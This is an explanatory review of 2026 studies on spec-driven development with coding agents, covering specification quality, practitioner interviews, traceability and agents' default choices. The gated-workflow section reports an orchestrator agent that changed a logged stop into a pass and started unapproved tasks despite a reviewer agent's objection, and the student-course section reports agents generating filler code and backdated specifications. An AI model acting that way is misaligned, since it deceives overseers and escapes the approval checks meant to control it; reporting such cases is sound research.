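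Because a specification for a coding agent usually comes with a plan and tasks, the researchers added three dimensions: whether the documents state what the work depends on, whether they separate required behavior from design decisions, and whether the plan gives the agent enough technical information.

Each repository received 0 to 3 points per dimension, for a maximum of 30. Four researchers developed the scoring rules and held two rounds of calibration, but the scores still depend on their judgment. Of the 109 repositories they could analyze further, 40 scored 18 points or fewer and 43 scored at least 23. The paper doesn't break the scores down by dimension, so readers can't tell which gaps were most common.

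From the highest-scoring repositories, the researchers derived 40 practices for writing specifications. They then compared these with 30 blog posts, guides and similar sources, selected from 280 search results, and found nothing to add. Several practices deal directly with open decisions:

- **Mark what is undecided.** An author can write "[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]" where a choice is still missing.
- **Give limits and say when they apply.** One project requires query results within 5 seconds for networks of up to 500 devices.
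- **State what the feature excludes.** One specification says that a feature does not capture screenshots.
- **List unusual cases.** A graphics project's table mentions triangles with almost no area and suggests "Filter or robust epsilon", meaning that the program could drop them or use a numerical tolerance.

The last example shows that even a specification good enough to serve as a model can leave a choice to the agent. The author noticed the problem and named two solutions but didn't pick one.

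The practices also separate requirements from design, which most specs in SpecMine don't. But Claudino and colleagues chose their models by their scores on the ten dimensions, so the 40 practices show how projects meet those standards. Determining whether meeting them leads to better software requires separate evidence.

### "Must", "should" and the gaps agents fill

Claudino and colleagues also asked 15 practitioners to rate the practices and explain their ratings. Most had long experience in software development, and 12 had used AI tools with written specifications for at least six months. A majority agreed with every practice, though the explanations are more informative than the ratings. The agreement is mild support, because the researchers recruited participants through their own network and showed them a finished list, and nobody tried the framework in a project.

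One participant's team writes "must" instead of "should" in its instructions, because an agent may take "should" as permission to do something else. That reading is reasonable, since "should" often marks a recommendation in technical standards. But people often write "should" when they mean "must". For example, "Users should sign in before downloading" looks like a requirement, but read strictly, it only recommends signing in. Fourteen of the 15 participants agreed with using such words consistently. However, the participant was describing experience rather than a comparison, so none of this tests whether agents obey "must" more often.

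Other participants described agents filling gaps without asking. One said that an agent facing an unresolved choice may "just assume something", and another described the agent "making a decision even if I don't". One team had specified only its database, and the agents modeled the rest of the program's data as almost a direct copy of the database tables, much as agents follow precedent in a repository. The participant who reported this attributed it to the agents having no other reference.

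Some participants did not see gaps as a problem. One thought that agents now work out quantities and keep documents consistent by themselves. Another expected agents to ask what to do when something fails, which would reduce the need to specify failures in advance. Claudino and colleagues reply that how well agents notice missing information and ask about it depends on the model, the prompt and the setup. The second participant also doubted that anyone would read all the documents that agents produce to link requirements to code. This is a fair objection to several of the 40 practices, because a specification that closes every gap does little to catch mistakes if nobody reads it.

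### Do better specifications go with better software?

Claudino and colleagues compared the repositories with the highest and lowest scores, using data from GitHub and an automatic code checker called SonarQube.

| Median per repository | Lowest scores (18 or less) | Highest scores (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Bugs flagged per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.235 |
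| Vulnerabilities flagged per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |

Projects with better specifications devoted a smaller share of their commits to bug fixes, and SonarQube flagged about half as many vulnerabilities per line in their code. The difference in the number of bugs it flagged was small and not statistically significant.

These results are weak evidence that the specifications made the difference. Across all scores, the rank correlation between specification quality and the share of bug-fix commits is −0.21, so a project's rank on one measure accounts for only about 4% (0.21 squared) of the variation in its rank on the other. The researchers identified bug fixes by commit messages that begin with words such as "fix:" or "hotfix", so a project that words its messages differently will seem to have few.

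Team size is another possible explanation. The last row of the table shows that projects with high scores had about four times as many contributors, and a larger team may write better specifications and also review and test its code more thoroughly. The analysis did not control for team size or other project characteristics, and Claudino and colleagues say it cannot establish causation.

### From the files to the code

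Neither study checked whether the software does what its specification requires. As evidence of this, SpecMine offers only a record of which specifications and code changed together. In a wider set of 5,979 pull requests that touched a specification, 81.2% also changed code. Agarwal and colleagues treat such a pull request as a sign that the code implements the specification, but call this an assumption, because the two may be unrelated or the code may cover only part of the specification. The specification also may not have come first, since a developer can build a feature, have the agent describe it afterwards and submit both together.

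The corpus also contains 435,401 references from OpenSpec task lists to code files, and records whether the task was ticked off and whether the file existed. Researchers could use these to find plans that nobody carried out. Some projects link specifications to code more explicitly, such as the student repositories in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), where commits name the specification they implement.

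These links lead a reader to the right code but don't show that it is correct. The sign-in task for the order export may be ticked, and the file may be where the plan put it, but someone still has to read the code or try the download without signing in to find out whether the rule works.

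## What practitioners report after using specifications with agents

Between May and September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners about whether they found their specifications worth writing and how closely they read them, which repositories don't show. The median interview lasted 55 minutes. Eight participants were tool makers, who had built and released an SDD tool, and 13 were tool users. The researchers also analyzed 99 Reddit posts and comments written since February 2025.

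Everyone in the interviews had used SDD and volunteered to talk about it without pay. The researchers recruited them partly from online communities devoted to the practice and from open-source projects that contain specs, so they are unlikely to include someone who tried Spec Kit once and gave up. The Reddit records are the ones that drew the most engagement, which may favor strong opinions. The interviewer pursued a topic only after the participant had raised it, so a low count in this section may mean that the topic didn't come up. None of the counts measures how common a view is among developers in general.

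### Which tasks get a specification

Only a few participants wrote a specification for every task. Most skipped it for bugs, small changes, prototypes and one-off scripts. For an urgent fix to a live product, one developer said, "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". Eight participants decided whether to write one based on the task's size or complexity, and seven based on its risk or uncertainty. Tool users more often considered size or complexity (six against three), while tool makers more often considered risk or uncertainty (four against two).

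Böckeler's trials from September 2025 show why people skip the workflow for small tasks. She asked Kiro to fix a minor bug, and it wrote four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story required a function to handle edge cases "gracefully" so that the system "remains robust", without specifying what the function should do. She then tried Spec Kit on a medium-sized feature, a pop-up window that summarized data from an existing dashboard. She never finished the feature, and thought she could have built it with ordinary AI-assisted coding in the time she spent running the tool and reviewing its documents. Kiro has since added a separate workflow for bugs, which addresses part of her complaint.

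Size is a convenient way to decide which changes need a specification, but it's a poor guide to how much a decision matters. For example, a one-line change might let people download the order export without signing in. One interview participant warned that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". Nobody described a team-wide rule for when to write a specification, so each developer set their own threshold.

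### More reliable agents, or better models?

Eighteen of the 21 participants told Agarwal and colleagues that specifications made agents' work more reliable. Tool users mostly described results, such as better code, less debugging and larger tasks that the agent completed with less supervision. Tool makers more often described what the agent receives, such as context that carries over between sessions. One of the other three participants preferred direct prompting to detailed plans.

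The agreement is broad, even for a group of volunteers, but the participants couldn't separate the effect of specifications from that of better models. A developer who adopts OpenSpec in January may notice in June that the agent makes fewer mistakes. By then, the developer has probably also switched to a newer model and gained five months of practice, so can't tell how much the specifications helped. One participant concluded that the improvement "has largely to do with models becoming so much better". Reddit users were more skeptical than the interviewees. After months of SDD, one team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

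Agarwal and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the benefit comes from the developer having thought the task through. Several participants said that drafting a specification with an agent made their own intent clearer. The agent asked questions and wrote a draft, and reading the draft showed them what the agent had misunderstood or what they hadn't yet decided. One tool maker reads each draft and asks, "is that what I want?" Others started with only a vague idea and built a prototype first, because they had to see something working before they could say what they wanted.

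The researchers propose a test for this explanation. Some developers would write a specification and give it to the agent, others would write one but withhold it, and a third group would write none. If the first two groups did equally well and both did better than the third, the benefit would come from writing the specification rather than from the agent reading it. Developers could then get the same benefit from any habit that makes them plan first, including using the planning modes built into Cursor and Claude Code.

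Specifications can also help people understand each other. A product owner told one participant, "Now I see what my developers are doing", and another participant's team came to depend less on its product managers and architects. But only three participants reported this benefit, all from organizations where specifications pass between developers and other roles. Seven others described collaboration as a purpose of specifications rather than something they had observed, and six of the seven were tool makers. For developers working alone, the specification mainly improved communication with the agent.

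### What it costs

The most specific figures on token use and time come from the same Reddit team that couldn't prove an improvement. Its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. This is one team's account, and the paper gives no details of the models, the tasks or the number of runs, though it fits with the interviews, in which 14 of the 21 participants raised token costs. One complained that planning consumed 80% of their tokens.

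Many participants saw this as more planning in exchange for less rework. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much rework there would otherwise have been, which no participant had measured. Seven participants reported faster delivery, but they generally credited AI rather than SDD. Another doubted that delivery was any faster, because verifying the code still took as many hours as before.

Reading also takes time. Several tool users found the long documents that agents write tiring to read, and one said that human attention had become the bottleneck. Some tool makers had the opposite experience, because they reviewed a short specification instead of the code. But in a small experiment described in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, five reviewers needed 48 minutes on average to check code against a specification and its designs, compared with 27 minutes for the code alone.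 They found no more defects with the specification, although they could link most of their findings to a requirement.

### How much of the draft people read

Nearly all participants had agents draft their specifications, so reading the draft is their chance to notice decisions they didn't make. Agarwal and colleagues list who reviewed specifications in which way:

| Main way of reviewing specs | Tool makers | Tool users |
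|---|---|---|
| Read them in full | 4 | 3 |
| Read parts or skimmed | 1 | 6 |
| Left the review mainly to agents | 1 | 4 |
| No clear answer | 2 | 0 |

Ten of the 13 tool users didn't read their specifications in full. The people who did typically worked in organizations where product managers, senior engineers and technical leads reviewed specifications together, so the difference between makers and users may reflect their workplaces more than their diligence.

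Reading only part of a specification matters most when people check little else. Ten participants approved the specification and then let agents build from it with little supervision, relying on tests, automated checks and reviewing agents. According to the paper's appendix, three of these ten read their specifications only in part, and another three left the review mainly to agents. Approval was supposed to keep a person in charge, but those six may not have decided much when they gave it.

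One tool maker defended reading only part of a specification, arguing that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express what people want, while much of the rest is background for the agent. This is sensible as long as the important decisions are in the parts people read. An agent drafting a specification for an order export could mention in the middle of a technical section that the download link works without signing in, and a reader who skips to the acceptance criteria would miss it.

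Böckeler objected in 2025 that Spec Kit's files repeated each other and the existing code. She found them so tedious that she would have preferred to review the code.

### When one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests

Nearly all participants relied mainly on tests that agents had written, and only some also reviewed the code by hand. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three. The tests may then miss mistakes that a developer overlooked when skimming the specification.

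Suppose a product manager asks for an export of "last month's orders", meaning the previous calendar month. The agent takes this to mean the last 30 days, writes that into the specification and builds the export to match. It also adds a test with two orders, one 10 days old and one 40 days old, which passes because only the newer order appears in the file. On 5 March, the accountant gets a file that lacks the first days of February and includes the first days of March. Since the code and the test both match the specification, only someone who knew what the manager meant could have spotted the error, most easily by reading that one line in the draft specification.

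Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) recommends a moderate amount of specification with enough executable checks "that review does not turn into guessing", and notes that a test checks the same condition every time. This consistency is an advantage over a tired human reviewer, but the test in the example would consistently check the wrong condition.

Some participants insisted that an agent must not review its own implementation. A separate reviewing agent may catch code that departs from the specification, but it has no better access than the first agent to what the product manager meant. Human involvement in the acceptance criteria or the tests may help more. Eleven participants set or checked acceptance criteria, defined the tests themselves or had people review them. Only two of these 11 described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six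 of the other ten. The numbers are small, and a person can feel confident in software that has undiscovered defects, so this doesn't show that the practice prevents mistakes. But reading a few criteria is at least a quick precaution, taking far less time than reading all the code.

### Implementation drift and spec decay

Most participants reported that their code and specifications diverged. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish implementation drift, where the agent departs from the specification while building, from spec decay, where later code changes leave the specification out of date.

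Their example is a rule about how long a user stays signed in. Suppose the specification sets the limit at 30 minutes. If the agent builds a 60-minute limit instead, the implementation has drifted. If the agent builds the 30-minute limit correctly, and the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code, the specification has decayed. The mismatch is the same in both cases, but someone should correct the code after drift and the specification after decay. An automatic comparison can detect the mismatch, but a person has to find out which limit the team wants. If an agent changes the code to match a decayed specification, it undoes a deliberate change.

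Eight participants, seven of them tool users, reported drift. One said that the agent sometimes "just goes off the rails" and does things nobody asked for. When Böckeler tried Spec Kit, the agent disregarded its own planning notes and duplicated existing classes. At other times it followed an instruction too eagerly, such as a rule in the project's constitution. More text would not obviously have helped in either case, since the agent had the relevant information and misjudged how to use it. Böckeler's trials were one person's work with the tools of September 2025, and newer models may not repeat the same mistakes, but the interviews suggest that drift hadn't disappeared a year later.

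People who saw drift often blamed their own instructions and added previously unstated conventions to an instruction file. This helps more when the agent lacked a rule than when it had the rule and ignored it.

Seven participants reported spec decay. Urgent fixes that leave no time for SDD are an obvious cause, because they change the behavior without updating the specification. Decay can also affect specifications that nobody was working on. For example, a developer who changes the 30-minute session limit may update the sign-in specification but not the shopping cart specification, which also mentions the limit. Some participants tried to prevent this by linking specifications to each other, and others by keeping fewer of them. Three participants, all among the seven who reported decay, threw their specifications away after implementation and kept a record elsewhere, such as in acceptance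 tests or an issue tracker.

Teams that keep their specifications need some way to notice when they go out of date. Participants mentioned scheduled reviews by agents and tests that run automatically after each change. The agents' checks weren't always reliable. One tool maker said a command for verifying code against its specification worked about half the time.

### What had changed by 2026

In May 2026, Böckeler discussed the subject again on the Thoughtworks Technology Podcast with Laura Tacho, a senior technologist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which makes Kiro. Some things had improved since the 2025 trials. Böckeler had recently used a tool that read the code base during planning and pointed out gaps in her rough description, and she found this very useful. She also knew of product managers who had started working with coding agents, and thought they could benefit from asking the agents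 about existing software without needing a developer to explain it. She often writes a specification herself before giving an agent a task.

The basic practice had changed less. Most people Böckeler saw were still working spec-first, and "spec" could mean anything from a longer prompt to 50 files. Teams also still disagreed about how much structure they needed. Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026), a short assessment from April, describes some that rely on increasingly capable agents with minimal structure and others that prefer defined workflows and detailed specifications.

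Tacho's strongest argument was that SDD gives developers an immediate reason to keep specifications current. Documentation has always gone out of date, she said, partly because the developer who maintains it rarely benefits. With SDD, an outdated specification causes trouble the next time an agent builds on it, and developers can have the agent make the update. This is plausible for a feature that changes every week, but if nobody touches a feature for a year, the trouble comes much later, and perhaps to someone else. Tacho had seen only a few teams that kept everything up to date well. She also reported that small teams of product managers, designers and engineers had used SDD to ship reliable software, but she works for AWS, so she isn't a neutral witness.

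Böckeler had heard similar promises about documentation. She pointed out that developers can now ask an agent to explain the code when needed, which makes permanent documents less valuable. But from an explanation based on the code, developers would learn that a session lasts 60 minutes, not whether anyone had chosen that number.

She was even less convinced that people read what the tools produce. Users often tell each other to check every document, because a wrong assumption early on carries through to the code. "Are you really, really reading all of these markdown files", she asked, and predicted a backlash in which developers would admit that they weren't. The files might still be useful to agents, but people would need to make the important decisions somewhere else. Agarwal and colleagues propose that tools should show the intended behavior first and highlight every change to the acceptance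 criteria, so that someone with only five minutes spends them on the lines that define what the software must do.

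## Tracing finished work back to its specification

Interviews depend on what developers remember and choose to mention. Three studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using records, made during the project, that link the finished work to a specification.

Reconstructing the links between requirements and code after the code is written works poorly. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, used language models to match requirements to source files in three benchmark projects. In their best-balanced method, one model generates arguments for links, another generates arguments against them, and a third decides. This method found 71.0% of the true links, but only 24.5% of the links it proposed were correct. The task is hard partly because one requirement can involve many files. In a tourism program,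 for example, six files implement tourists' feedback on a site, but earlier methods found only the two whose wording resembled the requirement.

### A course in which every commit names its specification

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro study an assignment from an elective course at a Latin American university. On 29 September 2026, 18 pairs of students began using coding agents to build an application, which they had to publish within a week. They had to write a dated specification for each part before its code, record every prompt, and add two labels to each commit message. "Agent:" named the tool and model, or "none" for handwritten code, and "Spec:" named the specification that the commit implemented. Ten pairs used Claude Code, and seven used more than one tool, so the results don't describe any single model.

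The researchers' scripts computed the share of traceable code by reading each commit's "Spec:" label and checking that the specification existed at that point. If it did, every line the commit added counted as traced. Suppose a pair commits 300 lines under the label of an order export specification. All 300 count, including the lines that separate values with semicolons, even if the specification never mentions separators. If the pair forgets the label, none of the lines count, however closely they follow the specification.

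By this measure, 39% of all added lines trace back to a specification.

### Why the 39% is hard to interpret

The assignment also required at least 100,000 lines of code. The median project had 11,115, and only three reached the target. All three contained large amounts of generated code that the application never uses.

| Project | Lines of code | Traced to a spec | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 201,848 | 2% | 97%, mostly tests that don't test the application |
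| UmbraTrail | 196,302 | 0% | About a third, unused game content and the scripts that generated it |
| DeliveryFast | 137,733 | 100% | 99.5%, mostly functions that the application never calls |

DeliveryFast, Trim and UmbraTrail make up 69% of all the code the students delivered, so they dominate the total. DeliveryFast has a perfect tracing score, although its actual application is only 742 lines long. Trim and UmbraTrail pull the total down. Weighting each project's traced share by its final size gives 40%, close to the published figure. Without these three projects, the weighted share is about 70%. The median project's traced share is 79%.

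Teams can also score zero for different reasons. Two other teams wrote specifications but never used the "Spec:" label, so none of their code counts as traced. UmbraTrail's team had no specifications until the day of the deadline, when a student asked the agent for some that would appear to date from the start of the project. The team then replaced the repository's history with one that contained 22 backdated commits adding specifications, three of them dated before the repository existed. Pinto and colleagues discovered this from GitHub's separate activity log, which still led to the original history.

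Few professional teams face such a line target, and the students also knew that their records would affect their grades. One student blamed "the stress of the 100 thousand lines and little time" for not reviewing much of the code. DeliveryFast's agent suggested generating code automatically to meet the target and wrote the script, while UmbraTrail's agent warned that files created only for their length would be "artificial inflation". The 39% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary software teams, and even in this course it reflects filler and labeling habits more than the influence of specifications.

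### Who wrote the students' specifications

The course treated specifications as the students' way to stay in control. But agents committed 191 of the 277 (69%), and students declared only three as handwritten. The other 83 have no declared origin, and agents wrote at least some of those too.

The researchers found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a specification. Their median length was 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". One team used 66 words to request a specification for every part of its application. A short prompt may follow a long conversation in which the student explained what they wanted, so prompt length alone doesn't show how much the agent decided. The median specification had 544 words, and any details missing from the prompt had to come from either the student or the agent.

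Good traceability did not mean more human involvement. Of the specifications that agents had committed, 88% had at least one commit implementing them, compared with only 31% of those with no declared origin. Part of this gap is probably due to labeling, since a team that doesn't label a specification's origin may also not label the commits that implement it. Students and agents revised only 12% of specifications after coding had begun.

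In a survey that 33 of the 36 students answered, the median student claimed half of the project's ideas and a fifth of its code, and had read 30% of the generated code before committing it. Students who had read more of the code felt more strongly that it was theirs (a rank correlation of 0.43). Their sense of ownership had almost no correlation with the share of their project's code that traced to a specification (−0.01). Reading may create a sense of ownership, or more involved students may read more. The researchers ran many such comparisons on a small group and call them exploratory.

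Tracing code to a specification doesn't show where the specification's ideas came from. In the RightMovie project, all the added code traces to a specification, and an agent committed every one of those specifications. One of the project's two students claimed credit for 70% of the ideas and none of the code, and hadn't read any of the code. The student's ideas may well have reached the specifications through the prompts, but the trace can't confirm this.

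The links also cover only code that exists, so every line of a project can link back to its specification even when a required feature is missing. A student from the course recalled that the tests kept passing while some requirements "had not been implemented".

### A workflow with approval at every stage

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a stricter process they had designed for Claude Code. They used it for nine features in seven projects between 11 September and the end of October 2026. In the surviving transcripts, nearly all the responses came from Claude Opus 5. Only four of the nine features were software, including a numerical solver and a trading simulation. The others produced books, a research dossier and the paper itself.

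The agent writes a record of the main decision, then a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user approves each document before the agent starts on the next. An orchestrator agent then gives each task to a new executor agent, along with a list of files the executor may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the names, sizes and modification times of the files in the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round. If a file has changed that none of the executed tasks listed, the work should stop.

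The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks:

- Six came from a cloud-sync program, which wrote temporary files, altered dates and restored an older version of a file.
- Three came from the orchestrator, which worked outside any task because the authors had requested or authorized it. In one of these cases the logs disagree about whether there was a request.
- One came from a verification command that rebuilt files missing from its task's list.
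- One came from an executor that ran a syntax check on its own initiative and left cache files behind.

The executors did well in these checks, making only one change on their own, which was trivial. The orchestrator was less reliable. It should have stopped the work all 11 times but did so only four times, three because of the sync program and one because of the cache files. In another case it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but the orchestrator carried on.

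The number of undeclared changes is higher than 11. Abdo and Brom read all 247 entries and found more among those the orchestrator had marked as clean, though they didn't count them. The check also can't detect undeclared changes within a permitted file. If a task lists the file that contains the order export, the executor can change the time zone or remove the sign-in rule there without triggering a stop.

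### When the check flags the wrong change

While revising a technical book, the orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. They answered by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as permission to replace the figures and added four tasks to the list the authors had already approved. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and started the work without asking the authors.

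The authors objected when they saw the replacement and ordered the orchestrator to undo it. The check flagged the reversal because it wasn't on the task list, but it hadn't flagged the replacement, which had tasks there. The check had compared the files with the task list correctly, but the list no longer matched what the authors had approved.

### Defects in the documents themselves

The reviewing agent also checks each document against a fixed list of defects before the user approves it. The orchestrator has to fix any blocking defects before handing over the document. The reviewing agent found at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 first reviews, including those of all four specifications and all four task lists.

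The most frequent problems in the specifications were technical claims without proof and acceptance criteria that depend on personal judgment. The reviewer also cited "spec that decides on its own" six times, presumably for specifications that settled something the earlier decision record had left open, and flagged tasks that left a decision to the executor five times. If these findings are right, drafts regularly contained decisions that an agent had made or postponed, even though the process was designed to put every decision before a person.

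However, nobody verified that the findings were real defects, and none of the 20 documents came from a software project. The surviving reports all concern the books, the dossier and the paper. The evidence on undeclared changes is somewhat more relevant to coding, because 111 of the 247 checks were in software projects.

The study also had no control group, so it can't show whether the file lists were what kept the executors within bounds. The authors ran every project themselves. Claude Code analyzed the data under their direction, largely from logs it had written.

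### One refactoring and 31 rounds of checking

The previous two studies link code to documents by labels and file names. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) had an agent compare the code with the content of the specification. He studied a single refactoring of AICode, a coding agent that he develops alone and his company distributes. AICode had 717,725 lines of TypeScript in 3,648 files. Closing the panel that displayed an AI request ended the request. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue in the background, so that a user who reopened the panel would see the output so far and then the live stream, with nothing lost or repeated.

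AICode did the work itself, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It went through these steps in July 2026:

1. The agent wrote a specification from Abenhaïm's prompt and one further exchange. He skimmed it.
2. In 14 rounds, new sessions of the agent compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The planned scope grew from 110 to 160 files. The last round found nothing, and Abenhaïm froze the specification.
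3. The agent wrote the code in a little over two hours, and another session fixed the errors that the compiler and tests reported.
4. In 17 more rounds, new sessions compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. The last two rounds found nothing.

No one ran the program until then. It behaved as specified, and Abenhaïm noticed no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The whole operation took three days and cost $2,430 in model use, and no person reviewed the code.

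The number of corrections to the code rose and fell between rounds. There were 10, 12, 9 and 21 in the first four rounds, 2 in the fifth and 13 in the eighth. Round 15 had 10, just before the two empty rounds that ended the process. Those two rounds are reasonable evidence that the agent had little left to report. But every round used the same model, so a mistake that it tends to overlook could survive all 17.

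The finished change touched 189 files, at least 29 of them outside the 160 that the frozen specification had in scope. Abenhaïm explains that 160 was the number planned at the time of the freeze, and that implementation and checking brought in more. This happened even after 14 rounds of searching the existing code for anything the plan had missed, which fits Swartout and Balzer's argument that some decisions only come up during the work.

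### A stop button and an order of events

A person decided in detail what the user would see, and the specification conveyed those decisions to the agent. Since closing the panel would no longer end a request, Abenhaïm's prompt included a stop button that appears only while the panel is closed and the request is still running, and that becomes inactive after one click.

Abenhaïm didn't specify what happens when the panel reopens. The program then has to start the panel, replay the earlier output and display new output as it arrives, and these steps can interfere with each other. The agent chose an order and wrote it into the 55-page specification. On the Hugging Face page for *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a reader asked Abenhaïm how he knew the agent had chosen correctly in such cases. He replied that he didn't know, and that the task was far too complicated for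 him.

The button and the order of events were checked the same way in the 17 rounds, because both were in the specification. If the agent had chosen a bad order, code that followed it would still have passed. The thirty sessions of ordinary use are better evidence for the chosen order, because Abenhaïm could have seen lost or repeated text whatever the specification required. After the release he revised one interface decision, which meant changing a single source file and its tests.

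This is only one task, and the agent's maker chose it, carried it out and reported it himself. He published the final specification and more than 1,500 pages of logs, so others can inspect the process, but they can't repeat it because the code is private.

### What the links establish

| | Student course | Gated workflow | AICode refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record connects | Added lines with a specification | Changed files with tasks | Code with the content of the specification |
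| Who makes the connection | Whoever writes the commit message, usually an agent | The orchestrator | New sessions of the same agent |
| What a good result means | The commit names an existing specification | An executed task listed the file | The agent finds no more deviations |

The AICode comparison is the most informative of the three because it can detect code that contradicts the specification. The other two records take less work to keep and are easier for someone else to check, but such code can pass both.

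More detailed labels don't solve this. In *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, Panda (2026) had models cite a numbered requirement on every non-trivial line of code, then used a program to search for numbers that weren't in the specification. It detected 86.4% of planted additions in code by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (20 tasks) and 88.0% in code by GLM-5-turbo (50 tasks). But Panda had given the planted lines invented numbers, which is what the program looks for. It would miss an unwanted line that cites a real requirement. For example, the line that puts semicolons into the order export could cite "export orders as CSV", although that requirement doesn't specify the separator.

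A link also doesn't show that the specification came before the code, as with the pull requests in SpecMine. In the student course, 14% of the specifications entered the repository in the same commit as the code they describe, so it is unknown which was written first. Even a specification that came first may only state what the agent would have done without it.

Finding out who made a decision requires a different kind of record. The first document in Abdo and Brom's workflow comes from an interview in which the agent asks one question at a time, and it lists the rejected alternatives next to the chosen one. Aporia, the question-asking tool by Kasibatla and colleagues, pairs each recorded decision with a description of how the code should behave. With either record, a reader can start from a person's choice and look for its effect in the software. Both depend on the agent recognizing that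 there is a decision to ask about. In the AICode refactoring, such a record would include the order of events on reopening only if the agent had asked Abenhaïm about it instead of deciding it in the specification.

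## Experiments on what agents do where the specification is silent

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,625 trials with four models, designed to separate agents' defaults from repository precedent by changing only the code or the instructions around each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

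### One identifier, three stages

In most trials, agents extended a small task manager that the researchers had written in Python. Other programs use it by sending requests to its endpoints, addresses that each handle one kind of request. Three endpoints create, update and list tasks, and three do the same for projects. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task, including its identifier. The endpoint could send the identifier as a number (1) or as text ("1"). The agent's instructions did not specify which, and hidden tests accepted both.

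The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers removed all six endpoints and kept only the data model, the database setup and the basic structure of the program. The agent's choice then shows its default.
2. They restored the endpoints and rewrote some or all of them to send identifiers as text. This shows how far the agent follows repository precedent.
3. They made all six endpoints send numbers and asked for text in the new one, using a written rule, a code example, both or neither. This shows whether an instruction can override the existing code.

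They studied five choices besides the identifier and repeated every setup 15 times per model, each time in a fresh copy of the project. The third stage covered only two of the six choices and two of the four models.

### Four models with the same defaults

Without endpoints to copy, all four models preferred the same option for every choice.

| Open decision | Shared default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
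| Task identifier | Number | Text |
| Field name | project_id | projectId |
| Format of the reply | The data alone | The data inside a wrapper called "data" |
| Name of a yes-or-no field | completed | is_completed |
| Task doesn't exist | The endpoint returns the error itself | The endpoint passes the error to central code |
| Finding a priority's label | Lookup table | Chain of if-statements |

The agents chose the default in 359 of 360 trials. In the other trial, Sonnet didn't use a lookup table. At that rate, an agent facing six independent decisions would choose the default for all six in 98% of its attempts. The models came from two companies, so agreement between different vendors' agents doesn't rule out a shared default.

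Zhu and colleagues observe that each default is the most direct way to write the behavior in Python, while each alternative adds something the task doesn't call for, such as a conversion or a longer name. The remaining code may also have contributed. The data model stored identifiers as numbers, so an agent that returned them unchanged was keeping the format the project already used. The researchers therefore describe the defaults as choices for this task, not as preferences a model would have in any context.

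The six choices are also minor. Some can affect other programs, since a program that looks for "project_id" won't find "projectId", but none of them determines who can see a user's data. Four models that choose the same field names may still choose different expiry times for a download link.

### Existing code overturns the default

When all six existing endpoints used the opposite of the default, agents followed their pattern, again in 359 of 360 trials. For example, agents used a lookup table in 59 of 60 trials without existing endpoints, but in none of 60 when every endpoint used if-statements.

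The agents' choices depended heavily on where an option appeared in the existing code. The new endpoint dealt with tasks, and agents used an option found only in the three existing task endpoints in 96% of trials (347 of 360), compared with 4% (13 of 360) for an option found only in the three project endpoints. The agents had not overlooked the project files. In 45 trials, Sonnet saw project endpoints that sent identifiers as text, and in 22 of them it explicitly discussed the mismatch with the task endpoints, but it followed the task endpoints every time.

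When the existing task endpoints were inconsistent, agents adopted the alternative in 21% of trials if one of the three files used it and in 49% if two did. Which files used it could matter more than how many. When the endpoint that lists tasks used "projectId", Sonnet copied the name in 11 of 15 trials. When only the other two task endpoints used it, Sonnet never did. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the influence of the list endpoint. Perhaps agents treat it as the closest example because listing tasks, like fetching one, only reads data. They tested Opus on only one choice and found no clear effect of this kind.

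These results only partly carry over to the order export. Suppose the website's invoice export uses semicolons, and no other code writes CSV files. The experiment always included task endpoints as well as project endpoints, and the two either agreed or differed. Zhu and colleagues did not test what happens when the only precedent is in a neighboring part of the program, so the agent might well copy the semicolons.

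In every second-stage trial, the task description told the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code, though it didn't name the choice. This is realistic, since many projects give contributors the same advice. But it means we can't infer from the 359 trials how often agents would copy existing code without such an instruction.

Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript, and found that agents usually followed the existing code but sometimes kept to a default instead. For error handling, agents matched the nearby code in all 945 trials that passed the tests and that the researchers could classify. For the reply format, they matched it in 355 of 417 trials (85%). They always did so when the existing code sent the data alone, which is also the default, but when it used a wrapper, they copied the wrapper in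 only 148 of 210 trials (70%). Sonnet ignored the wrapper in all 30 such trials in the Go project.

### A written rule beats an example

In the third stage, a trial counted as a success if the new endpoint passed the tests and used the requested option, which no existing endpoint used.

| Guidance | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 8 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 38 of 60 |
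| Written rule | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 59 of 60 |
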